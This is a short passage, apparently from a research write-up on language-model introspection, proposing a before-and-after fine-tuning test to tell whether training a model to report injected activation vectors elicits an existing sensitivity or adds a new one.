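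To help distinguish elicitation from teaching a new skill, researchers could test a model on Singh and colleagues' manipulated prompts before and after fine-tuning it to report injections, without using those prompts in training. Suppose the model mistakes the prompts for injections before fine-tuning, as Gemma-3-27B did. If it makes this mistake more often afterward, training has probably elicited its existing sensitivity to irregularity. If it reports many more injections but no longer mistakes the prompts for them, training must have added or strengthened something specific to injected vectors.
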